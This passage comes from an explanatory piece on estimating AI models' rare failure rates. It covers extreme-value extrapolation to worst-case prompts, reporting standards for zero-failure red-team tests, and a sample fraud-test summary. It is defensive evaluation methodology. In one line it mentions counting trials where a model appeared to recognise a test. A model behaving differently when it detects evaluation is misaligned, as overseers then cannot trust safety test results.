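Reweighting estimates the failure rate for one prompt at a time. Jones and colleagues address the other half of the problem, which is that a deployed model will receive prompts worse than any in the test. They measure each test prompt's probability q of drawing out the bad behaviour and convert it to a score, -ln(-ln q). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for the highest scores s, the share of prompts scoring above s follows

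ln(share) = as + b.

The researchers fit a line with parameters a and b to the ten highest scores and extend it. This lets them use 1,000 prompts to predict the score that only 1 prompt in 100,000 would exceed.

For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, the forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. Underestimating less often is probably the more important advantage for safety.

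Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate but misses harmful answers worded differently. Angell and colleagues instead used their reweighted estimates of the probability of any harmful answer. They split 7,725 paraphrased prompts at random and used 30% of them to predict the worst prompts among the other 70%, with good results. This task was easier because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first and contained paraphrases of the same questions.

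Extrapolation replaces an assumption about the prior with one about the shape of the tail. Testers can at least check the second assumption by fitting the line to part of a large test and predicting the rest. But they can't check whether future users will send the same kinds of prompts, and attackers probably won't. The method also needs about ten prompts with measurable probabilities.

### What to report after a zero-failure test

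A reader can repeat these analyses, or replace the prior with a better one, only if the report of the test contains enough detail. It should include:

- The number of failures and the number of trials, with a definition of a trial. If testers sampled prompts repeatedly or built them from templates, the report needs the number of prompts, samples per prompt and templates.
- The sampling frame, how testers chose prompts from it, and any languages, products or users it leaves out.
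- The model version, sampling settings, system prompt and filters.
- The stopping rule, the number of other tests the developer ran, and what happened to crashed or discarded trials.
- How many known failures the judge caught and how many harmless answers it wrongly flagged, as counts.
- The number of trials in which the model appeared to recognise a test.
- The exact 95% upper bound, and the unit it applies to.
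- The posterior mean and upper bound under each prior in a stated set, with the date on which the developer fixed the set and the earlier failure counts behind it.
- For any worst-case analysis, the belief, the evidence for it, and the result if the confidence were much lower.
- The expected number of uses, the range of expected failures, and any decision that changes within that range.

For the fraud test, the statistical summary could be as short as this:

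Testers drew 500 requests at random from fraud requests made to earlier models and sent each one once. None produced usable instructions. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate per request is 0.60%, or about 0.68% after allowing for a judge that caught 45 of 50 known failures. Without that allowance, six priors fixed in advance give mean failure rates from 0.05% to 0.20%, or 5,000 to 20,000 expected failures in ten million such requests. The test is too small to show whether the rate is below 1 in a million.
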